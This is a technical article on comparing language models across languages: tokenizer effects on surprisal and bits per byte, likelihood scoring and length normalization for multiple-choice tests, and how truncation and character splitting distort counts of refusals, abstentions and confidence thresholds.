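In their most strictly controlled comparison, they also found that translated text differed from original text but was no easier to predict. This is some evidence against the worry that translators' tendency to simplify makes translations easier to predict, which would favour every language except English in FLORES. Both studies used recurrent networks, an older type of language model, so their figures may not carry over to current models.

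Mielke and colleagues also offer a way to compare languages when some translations are missing. Their model treats the surprisal of sentence *i* in language *j* as a product:

surprisal = size of the content (*i*) × difficulty of the language (*j*) × random variation

The method estimates the first two factors, sentence content size and language difficulty, for all sentences and languages together. If a sentence has a content size of 100 and a language has a difficulty of 1.2, the expected negative log-probability is 120 bits. If the English set lacks a long, difficult sentence and the Bulgarian set lacks an easy one, a plain average would make English look easier. This method accounts for which sentences are missing from each set.

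In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic that languages are comparable. They conclude from their survey that performance gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalize tokenization, encoding and the amount of training text. They also cite evidence that speakers of different languages convey information at nearly the same rate per second. This makes it plausible that translations carry similar amounts of information, but does not establish it for any particular pair.

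The survey recommends reporting metrics per character or per morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) because perplexity depends on the tokenizer. Bits per character solves that problem when two models are tested on the same text in one language. But using it to compare languages reintroduces the differences between writing systems, as with the 4.00 bits per character for Chinese in the 120-bit example.

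### Adding up the alternative tokenizations

Sentence-level NLL has a small error of its own because it counts only one of the ways the vocabulary can split the text. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the entries a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. The string "cab" can then be split as cab, c/ab, ca/b or c/a/b. The true probability of the string is the sum over all four, so scoring only the tokenizer's own split slightly underestimates it.

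The number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so nobody can add them all up for a long passage. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling 30 tokenizations of each passage. They tested BLOOM on seven languages from FLORES, and the correction lowered the surprisal by these amounts:

| Language | Reduction |
|---|---|
| French | 0.10% |
| Vietnamese | 0.10% |
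| Spanish | 0.14% |
| Indonesian | 0.34% |
| Chinese | 0.46% |
| Urdu | 1.00% |
| Basque | 1.31% |

The effect is small because surprisal is a logarithm. If a sentence has a surprisal of 120 bits, a 1% reduction is 1.2 bits, which would require the alternative tokenizations together to be 1.3 times as probable as the usual one.

The error tends to be larger for languages with less training text and for text with long, rare words, so ignoring it puts those languages at a slight disadvantage. The difference between French and Basque is only about 1.2 percentage points, so the correction could reverse a ranking only if two languages were almost tied. The effect could be larger for Shan, Amharic and other languages in which current tokenizers still split many characters, but the test did not include any of them.

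### What a model scores before it has learned anything

Researchers often recommend bits per byte for comparing models with different tokenizers, since the number of bytes in a text does not depend on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, tested this advice on models that had learned nothing. They argue that all such models should get the same score on a metric that does not depend on the tokenizer.

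An untrained model gives roughly the same probability to every entry in its vocabulary. With *V* entries, each token costs log₂ *V* bits, so

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂ *V*

As a vocabulary grows, a text needs fewer tokens but each one costs more. A model that reads single bytes has 256 entries and scores exactly 8 bits per byte. With 65,536 entries, each token costs 16 bits, so the score improves only if the tokenizer needs fewer than half as many tokens as there are bytes. The two effects generally do not cancel. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained a byte-level BPE tokenizer for each language and found the vocabulary size at which an untrained model scores best:

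| Language | Best vocabulary size | Bits per byte at that size | Bits per byte at the largest size tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Chinese | none found up to about 1 million | – | 3.21 |

The Hindi result is so low partly because of how UTF-8 stores the script. Judging from the figures, the first 248 merges raised the average token from one byte to about 3.5, presumably because many of them assembled whole letters. Increasing the vocabulary from 504 to 262,144 entries then raised the average only to 4.0 bytes, while the number of bits needed to encode each token doubled from 9 to 18. The average probably rose so little because the tokenizers used GPT-2's rule for splitting text before merging, which separates Hindi vowel signs from the letters around them, so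 no token could cover a whole word containing such a sign.

Untrained models differ because a BPE tokenizer has already learned which byte sequences are common, so even a model that chooses tokens at random produces those sequences more often than random bytes would. A tokenizer that cut text into blocks of two or three bytes would learn nothing about which sequences are common, and Schaeffer and Koyejo calculate that untrained models using it would always score 8 bits per byte.

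### Why no metric can have every desirable property

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that this problem has no complete solution. They list three properties that one would want in a metric:

- **Only the truth scores best.** For a given tokenizer, a model that matches the true probabilities of texts gets a better expected score than any other.
- **Same predictions, same score.** Two models that give every text the same probability score the same, however their tokenizers cut it.
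- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing score the same under every tokenizer.

Suppose a metric has the first two properties, and tokenizers A and B give their untrained models different predictions. Suppose also that the texts' true probabilities are exactly those of A's untrained model. A second model could use tokenizer A but copy the predictions of B's untrained model. By the first property, A's untrained model scores better than the copy. By the second property, the copy scores the same as B's untrained model. A's untrained model therefore scores better than B's instead of tying with it.

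Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. The same is true of sentence-level NLL, which for a given text is bits per byte multiplied by a fixed number of bytes. Perplexity lacks the second and third, which makes it a weaker choice for comparing tokenizers.

Subtracting each untrained model's score from that of its trained version would give all untrained models the same score, but it would measure how much training helped rather than how well the trained model predicts the text. Suppose the model in the 120-bit example has a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, so that each token takes 17.6 bits before training. The English sentence then starts at 440 bits and the Hindi one at 1,761. Both end at 120, so training saves 320 bits in English and 1,641 in Hindi. Hindi appears to gain five times as much only because the tokenizer splits its sentence into more tokens, which raises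 the starting total.

Another proposed metric, the unigram-normalized loss, compares the model's probability for each token with how common that token is overall. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it depends on the average number of bytes per token, so it also depends on the tokenizer. Earlier researchers had supported the metric with a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. The correlation was that high because they pooled models of very different sizes, and larger models do better on both metrics. Among models of the same size, it fell to 0.057.

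### What sentence-level NLL can still measure

Despite the theorem, sentence-level NLL correctly measures how many bits a model and its tokenizer together need to encode a text, but it cannot separate what the model has learned from what the tokenizer contributes.

That contribution can favour some languages over others in a multilingual model. Before training, every token has the same log-probability, so the ratio between the totals for two languages is exactly the token premium. In the example, the Hindi sentence's total starts out four times that of the English one. How much of this disadvantage remains after training depends on how well the model has learned to predict the pieces of split characters.

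The sentence-level NLL of the 50 models in *Apples to Apples?* had no significant correlation with token counts, which suggests that little distortion remains when NLL is measured over whole sentences. But each model had a tokenizer made for its own language, which presumably kept most common characters whole. The result is weaker evidence about a multilingual tokenizer that splits nearly every letter of one script and almost none of another.

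Sentence-level NLL is more reliable for measuring how a gap changes between two models. Suppose one model needs 30% more bits for Hindi than for English, and its successor needs 10% more on the same sentences. Any extra information in the Hindi translations is the same for both models, so it cannot explain the improvement. The successor may have learned more Hindi or have a better tokenizer. If both models use the same tokenizer, the tokenizer cannot be the reason.

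A model with lower surprisal does not necessarily perform better on tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo used Meister's models, which have the same number of layers and were trained on the same documents but use 85 different tokenizers. They compared each model's bits per byte on the text of a benchmark with its score on that benchmark. If models with fewer bits per byte consistently scored better, the correlations would be strongly negative. They were −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for English grammar. Random variation between training runs weakens such correlations, but not enough to explain why these are so weak.

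The tokenization researcher Tomasz Limisiewicz replied that bits per byte should be measured on held-out text similar to the model's training data, not on the benchmark itself. On such text, fewer bits went with better mathematics scores (correlation −0.65). On multilingual text, however, fewer bits went with worse scores on English grammar (+0.31) and on one of the programming tests (+0.36). All of these benchmarks are in English or code, so we can't tell from them whether lower surprisal in Hindi goes with better answers in Hindi. Even within one language, bits per byte depends on how well a model predicts every detail of a text's wording, while many tasks depend only on which of a few answers the model gives the highest probability.

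## Scoring multiple-choice answers by likelihood

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluation software compares log-probabilities only among the options of one question. These are usually all in the same language, so anything that makes the whole language look easier or harder to predict largely cancels out. But if the options differ in length, script or how the tokenizer splits them, those differences can still change which one the software counts as the model's answer.

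### Letters or answer texts

There are two common ways to score such a test. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running benchmarks, gives the example of a school science question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core. In option-letter scoring, the prompt lists the options as (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma and (D) quartz, and the software compares the probabilities of the four letters. In answer-text scoring, also called the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software compares the probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as continuations of the prompt.

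OpenAI introduced answer-text scoring with GPT-3 in 2020 because it gave much better results. The method can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and it underrates strong models. Gu and colleagues cite the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 78.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, with answer letters but only about 60% with answer texts.

Weak models have the opposite problem, since they often score near chance with letters even when they know some of the answers. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, which introduced the FineTasks collection of multilingual tests in 2024, therefore used answer texts for small models in training and letters for finished ones. Some finished models that specialize in one language, such as Sarvam-2B for Telugu and the smaller Typhoon model for Thai, did very well at writing answers but still often scored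 close to chance on multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face suggests that these models had not trained enough to understand the letter format, or that the other models benefited from seeing more English. An evaluator who used only letters could mistake a model's unfamiliarity with the format for ignorance of Telugu.

### Labels that begin with the same token

The letters A to D are normally one token each, but a test in another language may use that language's own letters as labels. Neighbouring letters often share their first bytes:

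| Labels | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|
| Hindi क, ख, ग, घ | E0 A4 95, E0 A4 96, E0 A4 97, E0 A4 98 |
| Arabic أ, ب, ج, د | D8 A3, D8 A8, D8 AC, D8 AF |
| Chinese 甲, 乙, 丙, 丁 | E7 94 B2, E4 B9 99, E4 B8 99, E4 B8 81 |

Scoring each answer label by its first token does no harm if the tokenizer has a whole token for each label. But under cl100k_base, अ and ग both begin with the token E0 A4. Suppose these are two of the labels, and the model gives E0 A4 a probability of 0.9, followed by 0.2 for the byte that completes अ and 0.7 for the byte that completes ग. The whole labels then have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.63, so ग is much more likely, but this method gives both labels a score of 0.9 and cannot distinguish them.

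If all the labels share their first token and the software resolves ties in favour of the option listed first, the score is the share of questions whose correct answer is listed first. On MMLU, a widely used English exam benchmark, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that share to be 22.95%, so the result would look like guessing among four options. If instead one label has a token of its own, its probability is compared with the combined probability of all the other labels and any other text that begins with E0 A4.

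Reading only the first token is a common way to score multiple-choice questions (Wang, Hu and colleagues, *Look at the Text*, 2024). *RBCorr* (2026), a method for correcting a model's preference for certain responses, requires responses of one token each, such as "Yes" and "No" or the digits 0 to 2. Hugging Face's evaluation library, LightEval, has a separate category for single-token tasks, as Kydlicek and Habib mention in *Probability Metric + New Normalization*, their notes on a change to its code.

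However, there seems to be no documented case of a benchmark or program failing this way with native-script labels. The failure is a prediction based on how the tokenizer works, and two common practices prevent it. FineTasks uses the letters A to D as labels. The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, computes the probability of each option's whole string, according to Schaeffer and Koyejo, so it would separate अ from ग.

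An evaluator who wants native labels can encode each one exactly as it appears in the prompt and check that the first tokens differ. The encoded text has to include any space before the label, because most tokenizers use different tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues put a space before every label in the list so that each label has the same token there as in the answer.

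### Five rules for answer texts

Answer texts differ in length, and each additional token can only lower the total log-probability. Evaluators have therefore devised several ways to adjust it. Let *L* be an option's total log-probability after the question, and *L*₀ its log-probability without the question. The table applies five rules to an invented Hindi question with two options, "DNA" and प्रोटीन ("protein"). Scores closer to zero are better in the first four rows, and higher scores are better in the last:

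| Rule | Formula | DNA | प्रोटीन | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | *L* | −3 | −10 | DNA |
| Per token (1 and 8 tokens) | *L* / tokens | −3 | −1.25 | प्रोटीन |
| Per character (3 and 7 code points) | *L* / characters | −1 | −1.43 | DNA |
| Per byte (3 and 21 bytes) | *L* / bytes | −1 | −0.48 | प्रोटीन |
| Relative to the option without the question (*L*₀ of −9 and −20) | *L* − *L*₀ | 6 | 10 | प्रोटीन |

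The model's probabilities are the same in every row, but the chosen answer depends on the scoring rule. The model is marked correct under the raw sum and the per-character rule if the question asks what carries genes, and under the other three rules if it asks what enzymes are mostly made of.

The per-token result also depends on the tokenizer. If a newer tokenizer encodes प्रोटीन as two tokens and the total stays at −10, the average becomes −5 and the choice changes to DNA. EleutherAI left this rule out of its harness because it can give different scores to two models that assign every text the same probability. Others still use it, including *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which averages over tokens to score several English benchmarks.

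Even when all the options are in Hindi, the per-token rule can favour those with rarer letters, because the tokenizer splits these letters into more tokens. If two options both have a total log-likelihood of −8, but one takes four tokens and the other takes eight, their averages are −2 and −1, and the second option wins only because it has more tokens.

The last rule in the table, PMI (pointwise mutual information) normalization, measures how much the question raises an option's probability. Gu and colleagues recommend it for three English benchmarks whose answers contain unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath" where "bathtub" would be more common. It does not divide by length, so no unit of length has to be chosen. However, it requires a second calculation for each option and a choice of text to replace the question.

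That decision can matter more in other languages. Gu and colleagues use the English prompt "Answer:" for their English tests. The *L*₀ values in the table might come from such a prompt, and Hindi text is very unlikely after it. Part of the apparent gain for प्रोटीन would then arise only because a question in Hindi makes Hindi text more likely. After the Hindi word for "answer" (उत्तर), *L*₀ might instead be −7 for DNA and −13 for प्रोटीन. The gains would be 4 and 3, so the choice would change to DNA. The prompt without the question should therefore be in the same language as the test.

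### When options mix scripts

If every character in every option takes three bytes, dividing by length in bytes instead of characters makes every score a third as large and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Real options in one script come close to this. Hindi letters and vowel signs take three bytes each, but spaces and ordinary digits take one, so an option of ten code points takes 30 bytes if it is a single word and 26 if two of the ten are spaces. The two rules can rank these two options differently only if their per-character scores are within about 15% of each other.

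When the options use different scripts, the per-byte rule strongly favors the script with more bytes per character. A Devanagari option beats a Latin one as long as its average negative log-likelihood per character is less than three times as high. In the example, प्रोटीन averages 1.43 per character and DNA averages 1, so the rule selects प्रोटीन by a wide margin.

Options can mix scripts when they include abbreviations, chemical formulas or brand names. Poor translation can also mix scripts. Hugging Face found that many tests in other languages are machine-translated and may contain English words. An evaluator can find the affected questions by dividing each option's byte count by its number of code points and looking for questions where this ratio varies widely between options. Scoring those questions separately shows how much they contribute to a difference in results between scoring rules.

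Using one script throughout does not make length normalization neutral between languages. Gu and colleagues observed that some models did slightly better on BoolQ, an English set of yes-or-no questions, under the per-character rule. They call this an accident, because "yes" happens to have one more character than "no", and dividing by a larger number brings a score closer to zero. In Hindi, "no" is the longer word. Here is what happens to a model that slightly prefers "yes" in both languages:

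| | English "yes" | English "no" | Hindi हाँ ("yes") | Hindi नहीं ("no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Code points | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Per character | −0.27 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

The per-character rule selects "yes" in English and "no" in Hindi, although the model's probabilities are the same in both languages. Dividing by bytes would give the same two answers. The raw sum avoids this problem on yes-or-no tests, and Gu and colleagues recommend it for BoolQ.

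### Whether acc_norm divides by bytes or characters

The harness reports accuracy under the raw sum as acc and accuracy under the length-adjusted sum as acc_norm. Sources disagree about how it adjusts for length. EleutherAI gives a formula in a blog post that divides by bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo write that it divides by characters, as do Gu and colleagues.

The acc_norm function printed on lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* page divides each option's log-probability by the option's length in characters. A separate metric, acc_bytes, divides by length in bytes. An older version of the code, in a copy on Hugging Face, measures each option with Python's len function, which counts code points. The same file has a function for counting UTF-8 bytes, but the program uses it only for other metrics, such as bits per byte. For the invented question, acc_norm would therefore choose DNA and acc_bytes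 would choose प्रोटीन.

The blog post calls its per-byte result an average "per character". In plain English text, the per-byte and per-character averages are almost the same, which may explain why the inconsistency remained.

Because acc_norm counts code points, all the options need the same Unicode normalization before scoring.

The harness can also compute PMI accuracy, as acc_mutual_info, but older results need checking. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* lists a correction to the calculation in version 0.4.9. The older copy of the code contains an error, presumably the one corrected. It stores all the log-probabilities computed with the question, followed by all those computed without it, but reads them back as if the two kinds alternated. With two options, it subtracts the second option's score from the first's, instead of comparing each option with and without the question.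 It also uses the misread values for acc and acc_norm, so all three metrics were wrong whenever an evaluator requested acc_mutual_info.

### Why LightEval's developers favour tokens

Kydlicek and Habib added per-token normalization to LightEval because they had found it better than acc_norm for most non-English languages. EleutherAI's objection concerned a different question, so the two positions only appear to conflict.

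The code note gives no figures, but FineTasks, on which Kydlicek also worked, shows what "better" probably meant. The FineTasks team implemented 185 tasks in Chinese, French, Arabic, Russian, Thai, Hindi, Turkish, Swahili and Telugu. It trained 49 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens, and tested them repeatedly during training. A good task had to meet four conditions:

- Scores rise as training continues, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and training step.
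- The average score is more than 20 times the random variation between training runs (the team exempted tasks in which the model writes its own answer).
- At least one model clearly beats guessing.
- The ranking of the models stays consistent from one test to the next.

The team kept 96 tasks, and no scoring rule was best for all of them. When one rule gave steadier improvement and another gave less noise, the team usually chose the rule it had already selected for the same task in another language.

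All 49 models used the same tokenizer, so EleutherAI's objection, which concerns models with different tokenizers, did not apply to this comparison. The per-token rule can be a good choice for deciding which of two training datasets produces the better Hindi model, but a poor one for comparing Llama with Qwen. *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* also measures how useful a score is for tracking training, not how accurately it reflects what a model knows. A rule could favour longer options and still produce scores that rise steadily during training.

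The preference for tokens carried over into Hugging Face's later work. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training dataset, scores a story-completion test per token in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. LightEval's documentation is less specific, and Hugging Face's *Metric List* just recommends normalizing by length.

*DCAD-2000* (2025), another multilingual dataset paper, draws more detailed advice from FineTasks. It recommends the raw sum when options differ only slightly and PMI for complex reasoning and knowledge, but considers length normalization the most reliable overall. It also reports that the best choice depends more on the language than on the task, and recommends computing both per-character and per-token accuracy and keeping the higher.

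Keeping the higher score is risky when comparing languages. If a model's expected accuracy is 40% under both rules, and the scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher score will average about 41.1%. If the two rules always choose the same option, there is no gain. The method therefore raises scores most in languages where the rules disagree most. It is safer to choose one rule on separate data before the test, or to report the results of both.

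There is still little evidence about which rule works best across scripts. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares evaluation methods on Norwegian, French and Spanish benchmarks, which all use the Latin alphabet. It leaves French out of the comparison of rules because the French benchmark does not provide PMI scores. Only five of the Spanish multiple-choice tasks provide them.

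### Length bias and Bayesian accuracy

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length to normalize scores frequently overcorrects, replacing a preference for short answers with a preference for long ones.

This can happen when the end of an answer is easy to predict from its beginning. Suppose a five-character option has a log-probability of −4 and a twenty-character option has −8. With natural logarithms, the model assigns the short option about 55 times the probability of the long one. Per character, however, the scores are −0.8 and −0.4, so the long option ranks first. Dividing by its full length overcorrects, because it is four times as long but its log-probability is only twice as negative.

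Oostermeijer proposes a rule called Bayesian accuracy. It combines the model's log-probabilities with a prior, an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are, to compute the probability that each option is the answer. The rule is meant to remove the part of a score that changes linearly with length. It uses log-probabilities the evaluator already has, so the model does not have to run again. Across the benchmarks and prompt formats in the study, it showed less length bias than either the raw sum or length-normalized accuracy.

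Comparisons between languages can still be unfair after length bias is reduced, because the evaluator must choose whether to measure length in tokens, characters or bytes. When the options are in mixed scripts, that choice can change which answer counts as longer.

The model itself can also contribute to the preference for long answers. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. In 200 examples where the correct option was short and a wrong one was long, a small Qwen model showed no consistent preference in its early layers but began to favour the long option about halfway through its computation. The study concludes that the models had learned to treat length as a sign of a good answer. If translation makes a wrong option longer than the right one, such a model could do worse in that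 language even under a neutral scoring rule.

### What accuracy leaves out

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the weak link they found between bits per byte and benchmark scores by splitting the cost of a correct answer, in bits, into three parts:

−log₂ P(correct string) = format + decision + rendering

- **Format** is the cost of giving one of the listed options at all, instead of some other response.
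- **Decision** is the cost of choosing the correct option, given that the response is one of the options.
- **Rendering** is the cost of writing that option in the exact form the evaluator scores.

Consider a Hindi question about what enzymes are mostly made of, with the options DNA, वसा ("fat") and प्रोटीन. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| DNA | 2/64 |
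| वसा | 2/64 |
| प्रोटीन | 1/64 |
| "protein" in Latin letters | 3/64 |
| Anything else | 56/64 |

The model gives one of the three options with probability 8/64, counting both spellings of "protein" as the same option, so the format contributes 3 bits of surprisal. Half of that probability belongs to "protein", so the decision contributes 1 bit. A quarter of the probability for "protein" is in Devanagari, so rendering contributes 2 bits. The total is 6 bits, which matches the probability of 1/64 for प्रोटीन.

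If another model gives each of these four responses a quarter of the probability that the first model did, the format accounts for 5 bits instead of 3, and the total rises from 6 bits to 8. Protein is still twice as probable as either alternative, so the model still answers correctly. Accuracy depends only on which option is most probable, and the format adds the same number of bits to every option.

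In practice, the software usually scores only one string per option, and the alternative spelling does affect accuracy. The software compares 1/64 for प्रोटीन with 2/64 for DNA and marks the model wrong, although protein is the model's most probable answer when its spellings are counted together. Rendering adds no bits here, because each option has only one accepted form. The total is still 6 bits, but format now accounts for about 3.7 of them and the decision for about 2.3.

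Researchers call this surface form competition. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, by Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, uses the English example of "bath" and "bathtub". It reports that making a model more likely to give one of the listed options does not always lead it to choose the right one. Surface form competition could be a larger problem in languages such as Hindi than in English, because Hindi writers often switch to Latin letters for technical terms, which adds more alternatives.

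Schaeffer and Koyejo measured whether the format cost or the decision cost changes more when the tokenizer changes. They tested 49 trained models from two collections on four English benchmarks, scoring each model once on letters and once on answer texts. Each combination of collection, benchmark and scoring method gave one comparison, for sixteen in total. In all sixteen, the format cost accounted for more of the difference between tokenizers, although in one the margin was within statistical error. Every model was close to chance when scored on letters, so the eight letter comparisons show little about how tokenizers affect a model that can do the task.

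Untrained models show the same separation. At the vocabulary size that gave the fewest bits, about 39,000 entries, the correct MMLU answers took about 135 bits each, with 95.5 for the format and 40 for the decision. Increasing the vocabulary to about a million entries added 27.8 bits, 20 of them for the format, while accuracy stayed at chance.

The decision cost reached 40 bits because an untrained model assigns the highest likelihood to the option with the fewest tokens, which is often the Latin-script option when a question mixes scripts. Training should weaken this bias, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it remains in multilingual models.

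The format penalty, which lowers every option's log-probability by the same amount, cancels only under rules that compare log-probabilities without dividing them by length. Suppose a change of prompt lowers both log-probabilities in the DNA example by 3, to −6 and −13. The ratio of the two probabilities is unchanged, and DNA still has the higher raw sum. But the per-character scores are now −2 and −1.86, so acc_norm switches from DNA to प्रोटीन. A new tokenizer that mainly increases the format penalty could cause the same switch without changing the options' relative probabilities.

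## Counting refusals, abstentions and unusable answers

Scoring a list of options by likelihood always produces an answer, but a model that writes its own response may decline the request, say that it doesn't know, or produce text that nobody can score. Evaluators count these outcomes to judge how safe or cautious a model is, and token limits and split characters can distort the counts.

### Why the outcomes need separate counts

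| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The response declines the request | "I can't help with that" |
| Abstention | The response, or a scoring rule, withholds an answer because of uncertainty | "I don't know", or software that discards every answer with a confidence below 0.5 |
| Unusable answer | The response is neither a refusal nor a scorable answer | A solution that stops before its result, or a line of replacement characters |

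A refusal is correct only when the request is harmful. An abstention is useful if the withheld answer would have been wrong. An unusable answer helps nobody, but a safety test that checks only for harmful content counts it as a success.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how large this error can be. They took answers to harmful requests that a judge model had labelled non-harmful, and had a second automated check sort them by what the model had actually done. These are the results for four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) that had to answer in a given language:

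| Language | Refusal | Unusable | Declined because of the language | At least partly harmful after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50.5% | 28.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Hindi | 30.5% | 39.0% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| Swahili | 25.0% | 54.7% | 16.9% | 3.5% |
| Igbo | 8.9% | 69.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% |

In Igbo, fewer than 10% of the apparently safe answers were genuine refusals. Most of the others failed because the model could not do the task. Among larger and commercial models, 70% to 91% of the non-harmful answers were genuine refusals.

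No human checked the second set of labels, and some are debatable because a vague, generic answer may be either a failure or a deliberate way of withholding help. When the study stopped counting such answers as failures, the combined share of language-related and unusable answers in Chinese and Hindi fell from 51.5% to 34.5%. The highest failure rates were in Swahili and Igbo, which both use the Latin alphabet, so a model can produce many unusable answers even without character splitting.

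### How truncation inflates a refusal rate

Suppose a model receives the same 1,000 prompts in two languages and refuses 200 of them in each. In English, it finishes all of the other 800 answers. In the second language, which has a higher token premium, the output cap truncates 30% of those answers, or 240. Refusals are usually short, so the cap leaves them intact. The refusal rate in the second language now depends on what the evaluator does with the truncated answers:

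| Treatment of truncated answers | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as refusals | (200 + 240) / 1,000 | 44% |
| Drop them | 200 / (1,000 − 240) | 26% |
| Keep them in the total as non-refusals | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

If *r* is the true refusal rate and ρ is the share of non-refusals that the cap truncates, counting truncated answers as refusals gives a rate of *r* + ρ(1 − *r*), and dropping them gives *r* / (1 − ρ(1 − *r*)). Both overstate *r* whenever the cap truncates anything. Dropping truncated answers does so because it removes only non-refusals from the total.

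The third method is correct only if none of the truncated answers would have turned into a refusal. A response can begin by helping and decline later. If the evaluator can't tell from the visible part, the refusal rate could be anywhere from 20% to 44%, and only a rerun with a higher cap can narrow the range.

This can reverse a comparison between languages, as figures from Garg and colleagues illustrate. They gave four models 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, each with five introductions. Qwen2.5-72B refused an average of about 82% of the requests in English and 74% in Telugu across the introductions. The token limit truncated a fifth of its answers in Telugu, unlike in English.

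If the study's judge labelled all the truncated answers as compliance, dropping them would have raised the Telugu refusal rate to about 92%, well above the English one. The real effect would probably have been smaller, because the study also counted offers of a safe alternative as refusals, and these can be long enough to reach the limit.

The problem also occurs within the Latin script. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) gave five models 70 questions in both English and Norwegian and asked for answers in each language, capped at 1,000 tokens. Content filters blocked 26 of the 1,400 responses, all of them to Norwegian prompts. Another 110 answers seemed truncated, and about 70% of those were in Norwegian.

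Blocking therefore depended on the language of the question, while truncation depended mostly on the language of the answer. A single count of missing answers would have hidden this difference. The study's software had not recorded why each answer stopped, so the researchers identified truncated answers by their missing final punctuation. This method misses any answer that reached the cap at the end of a sentence.

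### What splitting does to a confidence threshold

Some systems answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstain or pass the question to a person. If the software computes confidence by averaging over tokens, splitting a character into byte tokens can change whether the system answers.

Suppose a system abstains when the geometric mean of its answer's token probabilities is below 0.5, and the answer is a single character to which the model gives a probability of 0.25. If the tokenizer has a whole token for the character, the mean is 0.25 and the system abstains. If the tokenizer splits the character into three tokens, the first might have a probability of 0.25 and the other two a probability of 1, because the first determines them. The product is still 0.25, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63, so the system answers even though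 the model is equally unsure in both cases.

The uncertainty can also spread evenly over the three tokens, as in the last column:

| Confidence score | One token: 0.25 | Three tokens: 0.25, 1, 1 | Three tokens: 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Lowest probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

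Only the product is the same in every column. An answer with probability *p* and *n* tokens passes a threshold τ on the geometric mean when *p* ≥ τⁿ. At a threshold of 0.5, a three-token character therefore passes even if its probability is only 0.125.

Using the product of the token probabilities (or, equivalently, the summed log-probability) removes the effect of splitting, but makes long answers look uncertain. If every character has a probability of 0.9, a one-character answer scores 0.9 and a ten-character answer scores 0.35. The product therefore works best for short answers in a fixed form. Averaging over characters instead of tokens also removes the effect of splitting, but brings back the differences between writing systems.

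A rule can also abstain when the model's first token has high entropy. Entropy is the average surprisal over everything the model might produce next, so it is high when many continuations are about equally likely. For a split character, it divides into two parts:

entropy of the character = entropy of the first token + average entropy of the remaining tokens given the first

Entropy measured only on the first token leaves out uncertainty about later tokens. Suppose a model gives each of the Hindi labels क, ख, ग and घ a probability of 1/4. If each label is one token, the entropy is 2 bits. If the tokenizer splits each label after the shared bytes E0 A4, the first token is the same for all four and its entropy is zero. With the same probabilities, the Chinese labels 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁 give 0.81 bits when split into single bytes, because one begins with E7 and the other three with E4. If the model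 abstains whenever first-token entropy exceeds 1 bit, it would abstain only when each label is a single token.

Splitting usually affects some answers in a language more than others, because the tokenizer keeps common characters whole and splits rare ones. Setting a separate threshold for each language therefore can't correct the distortion, as it could if splitting affected every answer equally. Suppose one Hindi answer is a single token with a probability of 0.4, and another has a probability of 0.25 but consists of three tokens. The geometric mean ranks the second answer higher (0.63 against 0.4) even though it is less probable, and changing the threshold doesn't change that ranking.

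### Confidence gaps that splitting does not explain

Models' confidence is less reliable outside English even when the measurement avoids most of this distortion. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested open models in English and 16 African languages, mainly on AfriMMLU, which has 500 four-option exam questions in each language. It measured confidence as the probability of the option letter, so the score did not depend on how the tokenizer split the answer's text.

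One measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence scores at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Seven models averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

Grimbly also calculated what share of the African-language questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English. The share was 7.6%. Recalibrating the confidence scores for each language did not raise it, because recalibration does not change their order.

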